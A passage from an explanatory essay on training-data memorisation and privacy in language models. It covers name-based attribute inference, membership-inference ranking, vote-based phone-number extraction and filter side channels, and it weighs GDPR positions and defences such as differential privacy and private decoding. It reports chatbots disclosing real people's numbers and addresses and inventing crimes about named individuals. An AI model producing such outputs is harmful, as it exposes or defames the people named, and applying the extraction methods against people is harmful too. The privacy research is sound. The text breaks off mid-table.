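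Each prompt was a sentence about the person, cut off two letters into its last word, for the model to complete. Those two letters were either the start of the true answer or one of 20 random pairs. With five wordings per attribute, that made about 105 prompts for a person with one true answer. The temperature was zero, so the answers varied because the prompts did. Staufer and Morehouse also ran the same prompts with "this person" in place of the name, to correct for answers that the model would give about anyone.

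Confidence here measures how concentrated the answers are on one value. It is near 1 if one value dominates and near 0 if the answers scatter. For GPT-4o, confidence was mostly close to 1 for famous people and around 0.2 to 0.3 for invented ones. The gap between famous and invented people was smallest for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. For Ministral 8B, confidence was almost 0 for every answer about an invented person.

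Concentrated answers suggest that a model has learned something about a name, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Many models kept answering "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for phone number. For the websites where a person has an account, average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of the answers were correct. The correction did not remove these stock answers, perhaps because a model gives them after any name but not after "this person". If so, a baseline that uses other names would be better than one that uses no name.

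Memory is the only reasonable explanation for some correct answers about famous people. The dates of birth that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave were right at least 83% of the time, while a blind guess at a full date would be right less than once in 35,000 tries. But famous people's birthdays appear on many web pages, unlike most people's phone numbers.

Staufer and Morehouse then had 303 residents of 19 EU countries test GPT-4o on their own names. Each person picked three attributes and judged the answers. The top answer was right 45% of the time overall, and at least 60% of the time for the first 11 attributes in this table. The last four rows are for contrast.

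| Attribute | People who chose it | Top answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% |
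| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

Most of the 11 successes don't require any memory of the person. First names usually reveal gender, surnames often suggest a language, and "zero" is a safe answer to how many people someone has killed. Accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% among those who thought it didn't.

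GPT-4o correctly gave 60.8% of the details that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32.2% of the others, which is some evidence for memory. However, people often post details that are easy to guess, such as their gender. Occupation is a better test because it is often online but hard to guess from a name. Of the 30 people who chose it, 25 said the information was online, and GPT-4o got two right. A rare name should also make recall easier because fewer people share it, but accuracy was 45.6% for rare names and 50.0% for common ones.

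Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not simply guessing, because it also did well on less common traits, such as blue eyes. A person's name could also explain this result by suggesting their nationality. Blue eyes are more common in Poland than in Portugal, and the sample included many people from both countries.

The prompts may also have helped. Some contained the first two letters of the true answer, and every random pair included a vowel, so a pair such as "bl" could appear only if the participant's own answer began with it. A stranger wouldn't have this hint, so the accuracy figures probably overstate what one could learn.

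The study is good evidence that GPT-4o can infer ordinary traits from a name, but weak evidence that it remembers ordinary people. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that they can't tell from their baseline whether a correct answer about someone came from data about that person or from many similar cases. The zeros for phone numbers and medical conditions come from 13 choices, far too few to rule out that the model has memorised some of these facts.

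### Clues in the question

Some prompts nearly contain the answer. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 32 languages. The researchers, who are not the group that tested diffusion models, gave three multilingual models the 100 tokens that preceded email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, and generated one answer per prompt by greedy decoding. They measured the longest string shared by the prompt and the true answer, as a fraction of the answer's length.

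The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 118 phone numbers correctly, or 0.23%. When it succeeded, the prompt already contained a string 85% as long as the number on average, compared with 18% when it failed. Many of the successes were fax numbers or extensions that differed by a digit or two from a number in the prompt. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero for phone numbers and email addresses in every language.

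This is a good reason to distrust extraction rates from prompts that include the surrounding text. It doesn't prove the models memorised nothing, because a model may well have memorised a fax number that resembles the phone number above it. Greedy decoding would also have missed any memorised facts that emerge only with repeated sampling.

An attacker who starts with only a name avoids this problem for phone numbers, though not for email addresses. A phone number that keeps coming up in response to the name alone, as in Case A, can't have been copied from the prompt.

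### Testing whether a candidate was in the training data

An attacker can also run a membership inference test on each candidate, which estimates whether a text was in the training data. Hartmann and colleagues note that a successful test shows that a model has memorised something about a record, but not what it has memorised. An attacker with a list of phone numbers would score each one and keep the number that looks most like training data.

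The simplest score is likelihood, the probability the model gives the text. A number's share of the vote estimates the same probability, so ranking by likelihood is much like voting without the sampling noise. Other tests try to discount text that would be likely even if the model hadn't memorised it. S-ReCaLL compares a candidate's likelihood with and without the original text in front of it. Min-K% averages over only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a memorised text has few surprising ones.

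Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, compared 11 such scores. They gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first halves of 1,000 passages that each appeared once in its training data, generated 20 possible endings per passage and ranked the endings by each score. Ranking by likelihood put the true ending first for 50.8% of the passages, and the best alternative score did so for 51.0%. On 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%.

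Even the best ranking was therefore wrong about half the time, although the benchmark's passages were chosen to be fairly easy to extract. Elaborate tests add little here because the same model generated all the candidates and made each one sound plausible.

The tests are more useful for deciding whether the top-scoring ending is true. Al Sahili and colleagues found that a true ending scored higher than a false one 82.6% of the time with likelihood and 87.9% with S-ReCaLL, compared with 50% by chance. An attacker willing to mistake 5% of the false endings for true ones could correctly identify 41% of the true ones with S-ReCaLL, or 37% with likelihood.

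They repeated this with phone numbers after fine-tuning two small models on Enron emails. The models completed 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers that appeared in only one email, which each model had seen three times in training. A correct number had a higher likelihood than an incorrect one about 91% of the time. So if a company fine-tunes a model on its own email, the model's probabilities can often be used to distinguish real numbers from invented ones.

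Luo and colleagues found nearly the opposite: eight membership tests performed close to chance on texts containing email addresses. But they compared real texts from the training data with real texts from elsewhere, and their models had not recently been fine-tuned on the data. An attacker has to separate one real number from the false ones the model generates, which is closer to what Al Sahili and colleagues tested. Neither experiment covers a stock answer like the one in Case B, which would rank first by likelihood.

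### Numbers that are almost right

A false answer can also be close to the true one. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri counted how many of the last ten tokens in each of 7,000 training passages were not the model's top prediction, given the correct text before each token. Pythia 6.9B predicted all ten correctly for 10.5% of the passages and missed only one or two for another 18.7%.

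They describe the remaining 89.5% of passages as partly memorised, which is too generous without a baseline for text the model has never seen. Their extraction method supplies one by comparing the model's probability for each token with a much smaller model's. With Pythia 6.9B, it recovered an average of 9.1% of the passages with one wrong token and 0.2% of those with two. It also introduced errors into about 13% of the passages that greedy decoding gets right.

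Their scoring formula is useful for baseline correction more generally. If P is the model's probability for a token and R is the smaller model's, the score is

2P / ((1 + α)R + 1 − α),

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 1 this is simply the ratio P/R, which recovered almost nothing, probably because dividing by a tiny R makes a rare token look important. A smaller α stops the divisor from getting close to zero. Chen and Shokri used 0.5.

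The same formula can score complete numbers in Case B, with R as the share among other names. At an α of 0.5, the stock number still ranks first, scoring 0.26 to the true number's 0.08. At 0.99, the true number scores 4, the stock number 0.95, and a scattered number that came up once in 500 answers 0.4. An attacker needs a correction strong enough to lower the stock number's rank without promoting numbers that came up by accident.

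Near misses can also help the attacker. Only 63 seven-digit numbers differ from a given number in exactly one digit, so a random guess will be one of them about once in 160,000 tries. If dozens of answers are one digit away from the same number, the model has probably memorised most of that number. An attacker who only counted votes for complete numbers would treat those answers as unrelated.

### A limit on every test of this kind

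All these tests depend on the model treating true and false numbers differently. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* proves a limit on how well a model with limited memory can do this. In the paper's idealised setting, a model has to store a set of random facts and score every possible claim between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. The facts are a tiny fraction of all possible claims, as with phone numbers.

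The paper proves that, under the standard measure of prediction error, the best strategy for a model short of memory is to give every fact the same high score, most false claims a score of zero, and the remaining false claims the same score as the facts. This works better than forgetting some facts or being less sure of all of them. If the model has b bits of memory per fact, the high-scoring false claims make up a fraction 2^(−b) of all false claims, and no score threshold can separate them from the facts.

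For one person's seven-digit number, there are ten million possible claims.

| Memory per fact | False numbers that score the same as the true one |
|---|---|
| 5 bits | about 310,000 |
| 10 bits | about 9,800 |
| 20 bits | about 10 |
| 23.3 bits | about 1 |

A related theorem covers any rule that accepts or rejects claims using only what the model has stored, even if the rule takes many steps or makes comparisons with other names. Such a rule can accept fewer false claims only by rejecting more true ones. With 10 bits per fact, a rule that finds every true number must also accept about 9,800 false ones per person, while a rule that misses half of the true numbers must still accept about two false ones.

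In experiments, models used only slightly more information than the theoretical minimum. Small networks trained on 15,145 random strings used about 12% more, and gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones. Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned on 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or real book numbers, used 14% to 22% more than the minimum.

This is the best theoretical support for the idea that hallucination hides facts, but it describes an average. The theorem assumes that the model stores all facts equally well, whereas real models memorise repeated text much better than text that appears once. If someone's number appears on many web pages, the model may store all 23 bits of it, and false numbers would not hide it. In Case A, the true number's lead over a blind guess already corresponds to 20 bits. The experiments also trained models to judge claims rather than to answer questions.

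### Checking outside the model

The limit doesn't apply to information from other sources, such as a phone call. In Case B, an attacker who called the numbers in order of frequency would reach the stock number first and almost certainly the true one second, even without thinking to compare names. If the model has one digit wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, there are 63 numbers to try.

Such checks can fail because the person may have changed numbers, may not answer or may deny who they are. The calls also bother strangers, such as Fernando, the Spanish engineer. But reaching a wrong number still rules out one candidate.

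A model's output can also be checked against published text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 outputs from the ChatGPT of that time for details such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, then searched for those details in a very large collection of web text. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real data, so dismissing such an output as invented would usually have been wrong.

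These outputs did not come from asking about named people. When Li and colleagues asked the ChatGPT of the same year for phone numbers by name, voting found none of the 300 Enron numbers. How often a model's personal details are real therefore depends heavily on how someone obtained them, and "these systems make things up" is a much better defence when the person asked by name.

The lookup may have missed some real data. In a separate set of 494 outputs, Nasr and colleagues found copied text in 150 by searching the web by hand, but in only 70 by using their collection. But a match shows only that a number exists somewhere on the web, not that it belongs to the person the attacker is looking for.

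In Case C, the attacker can't check the model's answer by dialing a number, and usually can't find a web page that confirms it. The attacker could ask the person, who has good reason not to answer, or look for medical records, but finding them would make the model's answer unnecessary.

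## Does doubt about an answer help the person it names?

An attacker wants to know whether an answer is true, but the person it names is more concerned with what the reader does next. Readers who can easily check the answer will probably do so, and many others will believe or repeat it without checking. A regulator or court may have to decide whether the answer disclosed personal data.

### Readers who can check

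Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review in May 2026 that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The article covered ongoing research by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals (the lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026). ChatGPT also gave a Gizmodo writer their own address and phone number, both out of date (*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, 2026).

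In December 2025 the technology site Futurism gave the chatbot Grok prompts as short as a name followed by "address". Sherman (2026) reports in *Dear Chatbots* that Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures.

These reports don't show that the models had memorised anything. Stout points out that a chatbot may take personal details from a web search, an uploaded document or the user's own prompt. Where the details came from matters for the theory of memorisation, but not for the ten people. Anyone looking for one of them could check the address by going there.

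Sometimes checking an answer harms the person it names. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes how the chatbots gave Fernando's number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. The number was wrong for a pharmacy, but it was a real person's private number. Customers discovered the mistake by contacting him, and by then it was too late for him to deny anything.

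### Readers who don't check

In August 2024 Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely said that Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had confessed in court to child abuse, escaped from a psychiatric institution and defrauded widows as a con man. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, explain that these were all court cases he had reported on. Copilot also gave his phone number and home address. A reader who dialled the number to test the answer would have reached Bernklau, and might have taken that as a sign that the rest was true.

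Magnussen and Böhme cite research showing that many users blindly believe text that is fluent and has no obvious inconsistencies. Readers who doubt an answer can still harm the person it names, because they often lose little by acting on a suspicion. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant has committed a serious crime. If hiring a criminal would cost fifty times as much as settling for the second-best applicant, the employer saves money on average by rejecting anyone whose chance is above 2%, including this applicant, who is probably innocent.

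### True details around an invented crime

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim, the town in the story, and has three sons. noyb (2025), a data protection organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint for him on 20 March 2025, which adds that the age gap between his sons is "eerily similar" to the one ChatGPT gave.

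The model may or may not have memorized the matching details. About one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim, so the city is a reasonable guess for someone with a Norwegian name. Three sons are harder to guess, but the complaint quotes only one answer, and noyb looked for matches after seeing it. Comparing several hundred answers about the man with as many about other Norwegian names would have given much better evidence. noyb also searched newspaper archives for a real event behind the story and found none, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*.

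Whatever their origin, the true details make the false ones more believable, especially to people who know Holmen. A neighbour who knows that he has three sons may see that ChatGPT got this right and conclude that it is well informed. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* quotes his fear that people think "there is no smoke without fire".

The story stopped appearing in ChatGPT's answers after OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to web search. In the complaint, noyb rightly says only that this might make the story less likely to return. If it still appeared in 1% of answers, Holmen would have to ask 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeated questioning is therefore useful to the person named as well as to an attacker.

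noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict its use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. It argued that Norway could decide the case because OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has nevertheless become the lead authority. In November 2026 noyb still listed the case as pending, with no update since 30 June 2025.

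### When regulators treat a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. Whether it applies to a trained model therefore depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which exists to make regulators apply the GDPR consistently across Europe, sets out a test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

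A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the personal data of anyone in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, is "insignificant". The likelihood of obtaining that data from queries, "intentionally or not", must also be insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore need less testing than a public one.

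Like epsilon, the test depends on the worst case. A model that readily gives out one person's number fails, however well it protects everyone else. The EDPB doesn't give a number for "insignificant" or say how many queries a regulator should assume. But five hundred questions take only a minute, so it would be hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to ask more than one. The model in Case A, which gives the true phone number in 10% of its answers, would almost certainly fail.

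The words "intentionally or not" also suggest that coverage can be enough. A user who receives someone's real number by accident has obtained it, even without knowing it is real. The test doesn't require the user to be able to pick the number out of a list.

Nor does an error necessarily put an answer outside the test. The EDPB notes that the personal data people extract from a model may be "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred)". It also wants evidence that the model's outputs don't relate to the people in its training data, and a wrong phone number attached to someone's name arguably does relate to that person. The test could therefore cover more than differential privacy does. In Case C, a person's record barely changes how often the model says "yes" to the health question, so the privacy loss is small. But the "yes" is still a statement about an identifiable person's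 health. (The opinion does not analyse the GDPR's stricter rules on health data.)

If a regulator can't confirm that the measures to anonymise a model were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. An output filter may make it harder to obtain data by questioning the model, but it may do nothing to stop someone from extracting the data directly from the model.

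### Hamburg's objection

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published five months before the EDPB's opinion, concludes that language models store no personal data. Its main argument is that a model contains only fragments of a name like "Mia Müller", such as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and numbers that describe how likely they are to follow one another. According to the HmbBfDI, these numbers reflect patterns in language, whereas an identifier such as a vehicle identification number points to a particular vehicle and, indirectly, to its owner.

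This fairly describes how a model handles a common name, but it doesn't explain Case A. General patterns of language would not make one number out of ten million appear in a tenth of the answers about its owner. The HmbBfDI also argues, correctly, that nobody can fully reconstruct the training data from a model, but that matters little to a person whose phone number the model reveals. The EDPB disagrees about encoding and holds that information can relate to a person even in a form that hides the connection.

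The HmbBfDI's second argument is close to the case for deniability. It says that plausible personal details in an output are not conclusive evidence of memorisation, because a model can produce a match by coincidence. To tell extraction from hallucination, researchers need the original training data, which companies rarely publish. The HmbBfDI considers this a disproportionate effort and possibly illegal, so it would not count as a means that people are reasonably likely to use. It answers the objection that Nasr and colleagues spent only about $200 on queries by saying that this figure leaves out their expertise, time and the nine terabytes of text they searched.

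That may be right for researchers who want to prove where a passage came from. It is much less convincing for a phone number, since someone can check the number by calling it, without knowing how the model got it.

Other German regulators have since moved away from Hamburg's position. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation in July and stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. According to IAPP's *The stakes of data memorization in AI models*, the BfDI considers complete anonymisation "generally not reliably possible". Two of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), said in January in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that data protection law still has to settle how to treat memorisation. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) goes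 further and argues that a model that has memorised personal data is itself personal data.

*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output, so the same model could contain personal data for one user and not for another. This fits the evidence on extraction better than a single yes or no, because the chance of obtaining a number varies so much with the prompt. It would be harder to enforce, though, because a public chatbot's developer can't know what every user will ask.

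### Why a false answer can break the law

Under Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, personal data must be accurate and up to date, and whoever processes it must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. noyb's complaint about Holmen relies on this rule alone, so noyb doesn't need to show that the model memorised anything or that anyone believed the story. Magnussen and Böhme trace the idea back to 1980 guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

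Hallucination is an awkward defence for a provider. A provider that says its chatbot invented a phone number concedes that the number was inaccurate. If the number is right, the provider may have disclosed it. An outdated number, like the one ChatGPT gave the Gizmodo writer, could be both an inaccuracy and a disclosure, because the model may have memorised it correctly from an old page.

The rule has limits. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), suggests that whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A short story about Holmen written at a user's request would be different from an answer to "Who is he?" Hamburg's regulator holds that the accuracy rule doesn't apply to a model itself, but accepts that people can ask a chatbot's operator to correct or erase what the chatbot outputs.

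Providers have also argued that their warnings are enough. OpenAI tells users that output may not always be accurate. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, replies that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. The warning also doesn't help readers tell true answers from false ones, because it accompanies both.

Correcting an error may be difficult. Heise online reports that in a 2024 case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. After Copilot falsely accused Bernklau of crimes, its operator likewise blocked his name altogether. Because he is a journalist, this may keep readers and employers from finding his work.

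In late May 2026, a Munich court ruled that Google is responsible for false statements its AI generates in search results, according to *German Courts Reshape Data Protection Landscape* (2026). The ruling doesn't resolve the dispute with Hamburg, because responsibility for a false statement is a separate matter from whether a model stores personal data.

### What an unverifiable answer proves

Stout argues that false statements may raise separate legal questions but should not count as proof that a model stores personal data. In Stout's view, treating a made-up statement as a leak would punish developers out of proportion to the harm, particularly if they never trained on the data. American law, on which Stout concentrates, generally makes people liable for disclosing, using or accessing information, rather than for statistical patterns inside a model.

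ChatGPT's story about Holmen is no evidence that its training data described him as a murderer. A court should also give little weight to a single answer that nobody can verify.

Stout also argues that memorisation is rare, citing the 604 memorised passages that Carlini and colleagues confirmed among more than 600,000 GPT-2 outputs, or about 0.1%. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, chosen as likely to be memorised, and found that a third were. Neither rate is the right one for judging a number that the model gives repeatedly for one person's name and for no other.

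The person named is usually in the best position to judge whether an answer is true, because they already know the facts. Participants in Staufer and Morehouse's study who judged GPT-4o's answers about themselves didn't need to see its training data. But to prove a leak, the person has to remove the doubt about whether the answer is true. Someone who complains that a chatbot has disclosed their diagnosis, for example, has to tell the company or a regulator that the diagnosis is correct.

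## Can a system be built whose false answers do protect?

A provider that wanted its model's errors to protect people could limit the number of questions, add noise to each answer, add noise during training, or try to make the model forget private facts. How well each design withstands repeated questions depends largely on whether its noise changes with each answer or stays fixed.

### Fewer answers, or the same answer every time

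A query limit gives the attacker fewer answers to average, while adding no noise and leaving the fresh randomness of sampling in place. With ten questions, an attacker in Case A has a 65% chance of seeing the true phone number but only a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice, so voting often can't pick it out. In Case C, ten answers to the health question reveal almost nothing. A limit is therefore better at preventing the attacker from identifying the true answer (selection) than from seeing it at all (coverage), and it helps less if the attacker can check a number by dialling it.

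Someone with fifty accounts can still collect 500 answers. Liu and colleagues note that restricting access only works if the provider can tie queries to individuals. The provider could instead pool all users' queries and block any question that comes up too often. But *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that such filters can reveal what other people have asked. For example, if the system blocks a user's first question about someone, other people have probably been asking about the same person.

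Filters that stop a model from reciting its training data have a similar flaw. Debenedetti and colleagues used one to extract private cryptographic keys from a training set, and the attack works even if the model hasn't memorised the keys. The filter blocks text that matches the training data, so a block confirms a match. A filter that blocked only real phone numbers would solve the attacker's selection problem in Case B, because the attacker could ask the model to repeat each candidate and see which one the filter blocked. Blocking every phone number would avoid this, but it would also block the pharmacy's number.

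A cache turns fresh noise into fixed noise by returning the same stored answer to a repeated question. An attacker can still get a new answer by rewording the question, unless the system recognises that it is the same one. If each wording has a 10% chance of returning the true number, an attacker who tries seven wordings has about an even chance of getting it at least once.

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so it has the same effect without a cache. But if the model in Case A generated the whole number in one step, greedy decoding would give the attacker the true number in one answer, instead of the 160 or so that voting needs. In Case B, it would return the stock false number every time. Greedy decoding therefore protects only people whose true number is not the model's top answer, and only until someone finds a wording that makes it the top answer.

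Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, tested fixed noise in a chatbot that looks up passages in a document collection before it answers. Such a system converts each passage and question into a list of numbers, then retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Yao and colleagues multiplied all the lists by one secret random matrix. The multiplication roughly preserves the distances between lists, so the system usually still finds something relevant, but it may retrieve a close neighbour instead of the passage with the private detail.

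The researchers asked each question ten times, assuming that the provider would block further repeats. Without the matrix, a system using GPT-2 and the Enron emails leaked 217 details, including 125 phone numbers. With the matrix, it leaked three, all web addresses. Because the matrix never changes, averaging the answers to a repeated question doesn't remove its effect, although a reworded question may land closer to the private passage. The method has no formal guarantee, and it protects the documents but not anything the model memorised in training.

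### Noise in every answer

Private decoding leaves the trained model as it is and adds noise whenever it produces a token. *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* gives the mathematics for the simplest version, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If q is the model's probability for a token and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the new probability is

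q′ = λq + (1 − λ)/V,

where λ is the weight given to the model. A token that the model is certain of gets λ + (1 − λ)/V, and a token that it rules out still gets (1 − λ)/V. No record in the training data can change a token's probability by more than the ratio of these two values, so the privacy loss per token is at most

ln[(1 + (V − 1)λ) / (1 − λ)].

An answer of T tokens can lose T times as much. The table uses a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which is about the size of the one in the paper's experiment.

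| Weight given to the model | Largest loss per token |
|---|---|
| 0.0013% | 1.10 (same as the coin survey) |
| 1% | 7.3 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 50% | 11.9 |
| 90% | 14.1 |

To protect a single token as well as two coin flips protect a "yes" in randomised response, the system could use the model's choice for only about one token in 75,000. The rest would be random fragments of text. Randomised response has the same problem with long phone numbers.

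The experiment used a model that fills in hidden words and has about two billion parameters. At an average epsilon of 50 or less per text, the noise raised its perplexity by about 350%, which made it unusable. Even so, the privacy guarantee at an epsilon of 50 is far too weak to be meaningful, because it allows a likelihood ratio of more than 10^21.

Actual attacks may fall well short of such a limit. *DP-Fusion* (2025) tested the same method on 100 documents from the European Court of Human Rights. One attack succeeded 16% of the time with λ at 0.1 and 66% with λ at 0.9. Perplexity fell from 14.2 to 4.0 over the same range, so the settings that made the text more readable also made the attack succeed more often.

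A smaller set of possible outputs helps. Suppose a system detects that it is writing a phone number and mixes in random digits instead of random tokens. With λ at 1/6, the loss per digit is at most 1.10. If the model gives every true digit a probability of 1, the system outputs each true digit 25% of the time and each false one about 8%. All seven digits are right in only one answer in 16,000, so 500 answers have a 3% chance of containing the true number.

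Because the noise is fresh in each answer, an attacker can still take the most common digit at each position. If the right digit remains the most likely one after an earlier digit is wrong, 500 answers will almost certainly reveal all seven digits, even though the full number probably never appeared in any of them. Low coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that selection will fail.

Mixing in a second model's answers is more promising than mixing in random tokens. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) combines models fine-tuned on private data with a public model. If their predictions differ too much, the system samples from the public model alone. That sample reveals nothing about the private data because the public model never saw it.

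Private and public models should disagree most when the private one has memorised someone's number and the public one can only guess. The user then gets the public model's hallucination, which is what a model that never saw the record would have produced. Of all these designs, this comes closest to a false answer that protects someone. The decision to switch models still depends on the private data, so it needs its own noise, and according to the paper this is difficult because the disagreement has no upper limit. The method also doesn't protect anyone whose number was in the public model's training data.

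Whatever the mixture, each answer that draws on private data uses up some of the total privacy loss the provider allows. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about interactive systems that look up documents. Suppose the provider sets a total epsilon of 10 and each token uses 0.01. Basic composition then allows 1,000 tokens, and the tighter advanced composition formula allows about 31,000. Because attackers can share answers, this limit has to cover all users together, and once it is reached, the system must stop using the private data.

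### Noise in the training

Differentially private training puts the noise into the model's weights. At each step, the developer limits how much any one training example can change the weights and adds random noise to the combined change. The noise is fixed once training ends.

The guarantee holds for any number of questions because of a property called post-processing. Anything computed from a differentially private result, without going back to the data, keeps the same guarantee. Every answer comes from the weights, so repeating a question, rewording it, or using extra accounts adds nothing to epsilon. The developer could even publish the weights without weakening the guarantee. RAPPOR's stored answers protect people for the same reason, and there too the designer knows how strong the noise is.

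The guarantee applies to a unit of data that the developer chooses, which need not be a person. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) studied VaultGemma, a Google model with one billion parameters and an epsilon of 2. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If someone's phone number appears in five such sequences, the epsilon for that number is 10.

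To see what this means for an attacker, let p₀ be the chance of guessing the private fact without the model. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) supplies a limit, which Liu and colleagues restate. The chance of guessing right with the model's help is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ.

The table sets δ to zero, which reduces this to the usual rule that the evidence can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, written as a probability.

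| Private fact | Chance of guessing it without the model | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any seven-digit number | 1 in 10 million | 7 in 10 million | 3 in 10,000 |
| Number in a known town | 1 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 | 23% |
| Health attribute (Case C) | 55% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The same epsilon thus protects a phone number very well but a yes-or-no fact poorly. In Case A, a model trained with an epsilon of 2 could give the true number in at most about 7 of every 10 million answers, averaged over possible training runs. Fewer than one run in 100,000 could therefore produce the 10% share in Case A, if the number appears in only one sequence.

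Copies quickly weaken this protection. The limit rises to 0.2% if the number appears in five sequences, 47% if it appears in eight, and 98% if it appears in ten. These limits are worst cases, but someone whose number is on many web pages can't rely on the guarantee.

The failure probability δ matters too. In their fine-tuning, Ramesh and colleagues set it to n^(−1.1), where n is the number of training sequences. For 20,000 sequences, δ is about 2 in 100,000, far more than the 7 in 10 million that the rest of the formula allows at an epsilon of 2.

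An older version of the limit took p₀ from the easiest guess in the population. If 5% of people shared an office switchboard number, it would allow a 37% success rate at an epsilon of 2, even against somebody with a private line. The newer limit takes p₀ from the chance that the particular guess is right.

Developers often remove near-duplicates from the data before training, and this can undo the protection. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant near-copies of a record and then test whether the model was trained on them. If it wasn't, the real record was probably in the data and caused their removal. One person's record then affects many training examples, so a guarantee that covers only one example no longer holds.

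### Text that was easy to guess anyway

Differential privacy limits how much a record can raise the chance of an output, but it doesn't directly limit the chance itself. Liu and colleagues prove that a model can be differentially private without keeping that chance low.

With δ at zero, their proof compares two limits. The first is on how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data: the attacker's advantage over guessing, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The second is the limit above on producing the right text, which depends on p₀. The second limit is higher whenever p₀ exceeds (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1). That threshold is always below one third, so if p₀ is above one third, the limit on extraction is higher than the first limit for every ε.

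In Case C, for example, an epsilon of 0.1 keeps the attacker's advantage below 0.05. An attacker could hardly tell whether the person's record was in the data, but the model could still answer "yes" 57% of the time. Comparing two upper limits doesn't prove that any attack reaches them, but we don't need an attack here, because a model trained without the record already answers "yes" 55% of the time.

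How much this gap matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Liu and colleagues are also concerned with copyright, and a model that recites a famous book is a problem even if the book is easy to predict. The gap hardly matters for phone numbers, because p₀ is tiny and so the limit on guessing is low.

The experiments support a modest version of the claim. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, differential privacy reduced extraction, but lowering epsilon had only a limited further effect, especially for ten-token passages. Office email is full of stock phrases that a model can produce without having memorised any particular message.

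### Hallucination as a by-product

Models trained with differential privacy also hallucinate more. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles from their titles and used another model to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. The table shows the average share of claims that the real article supported.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
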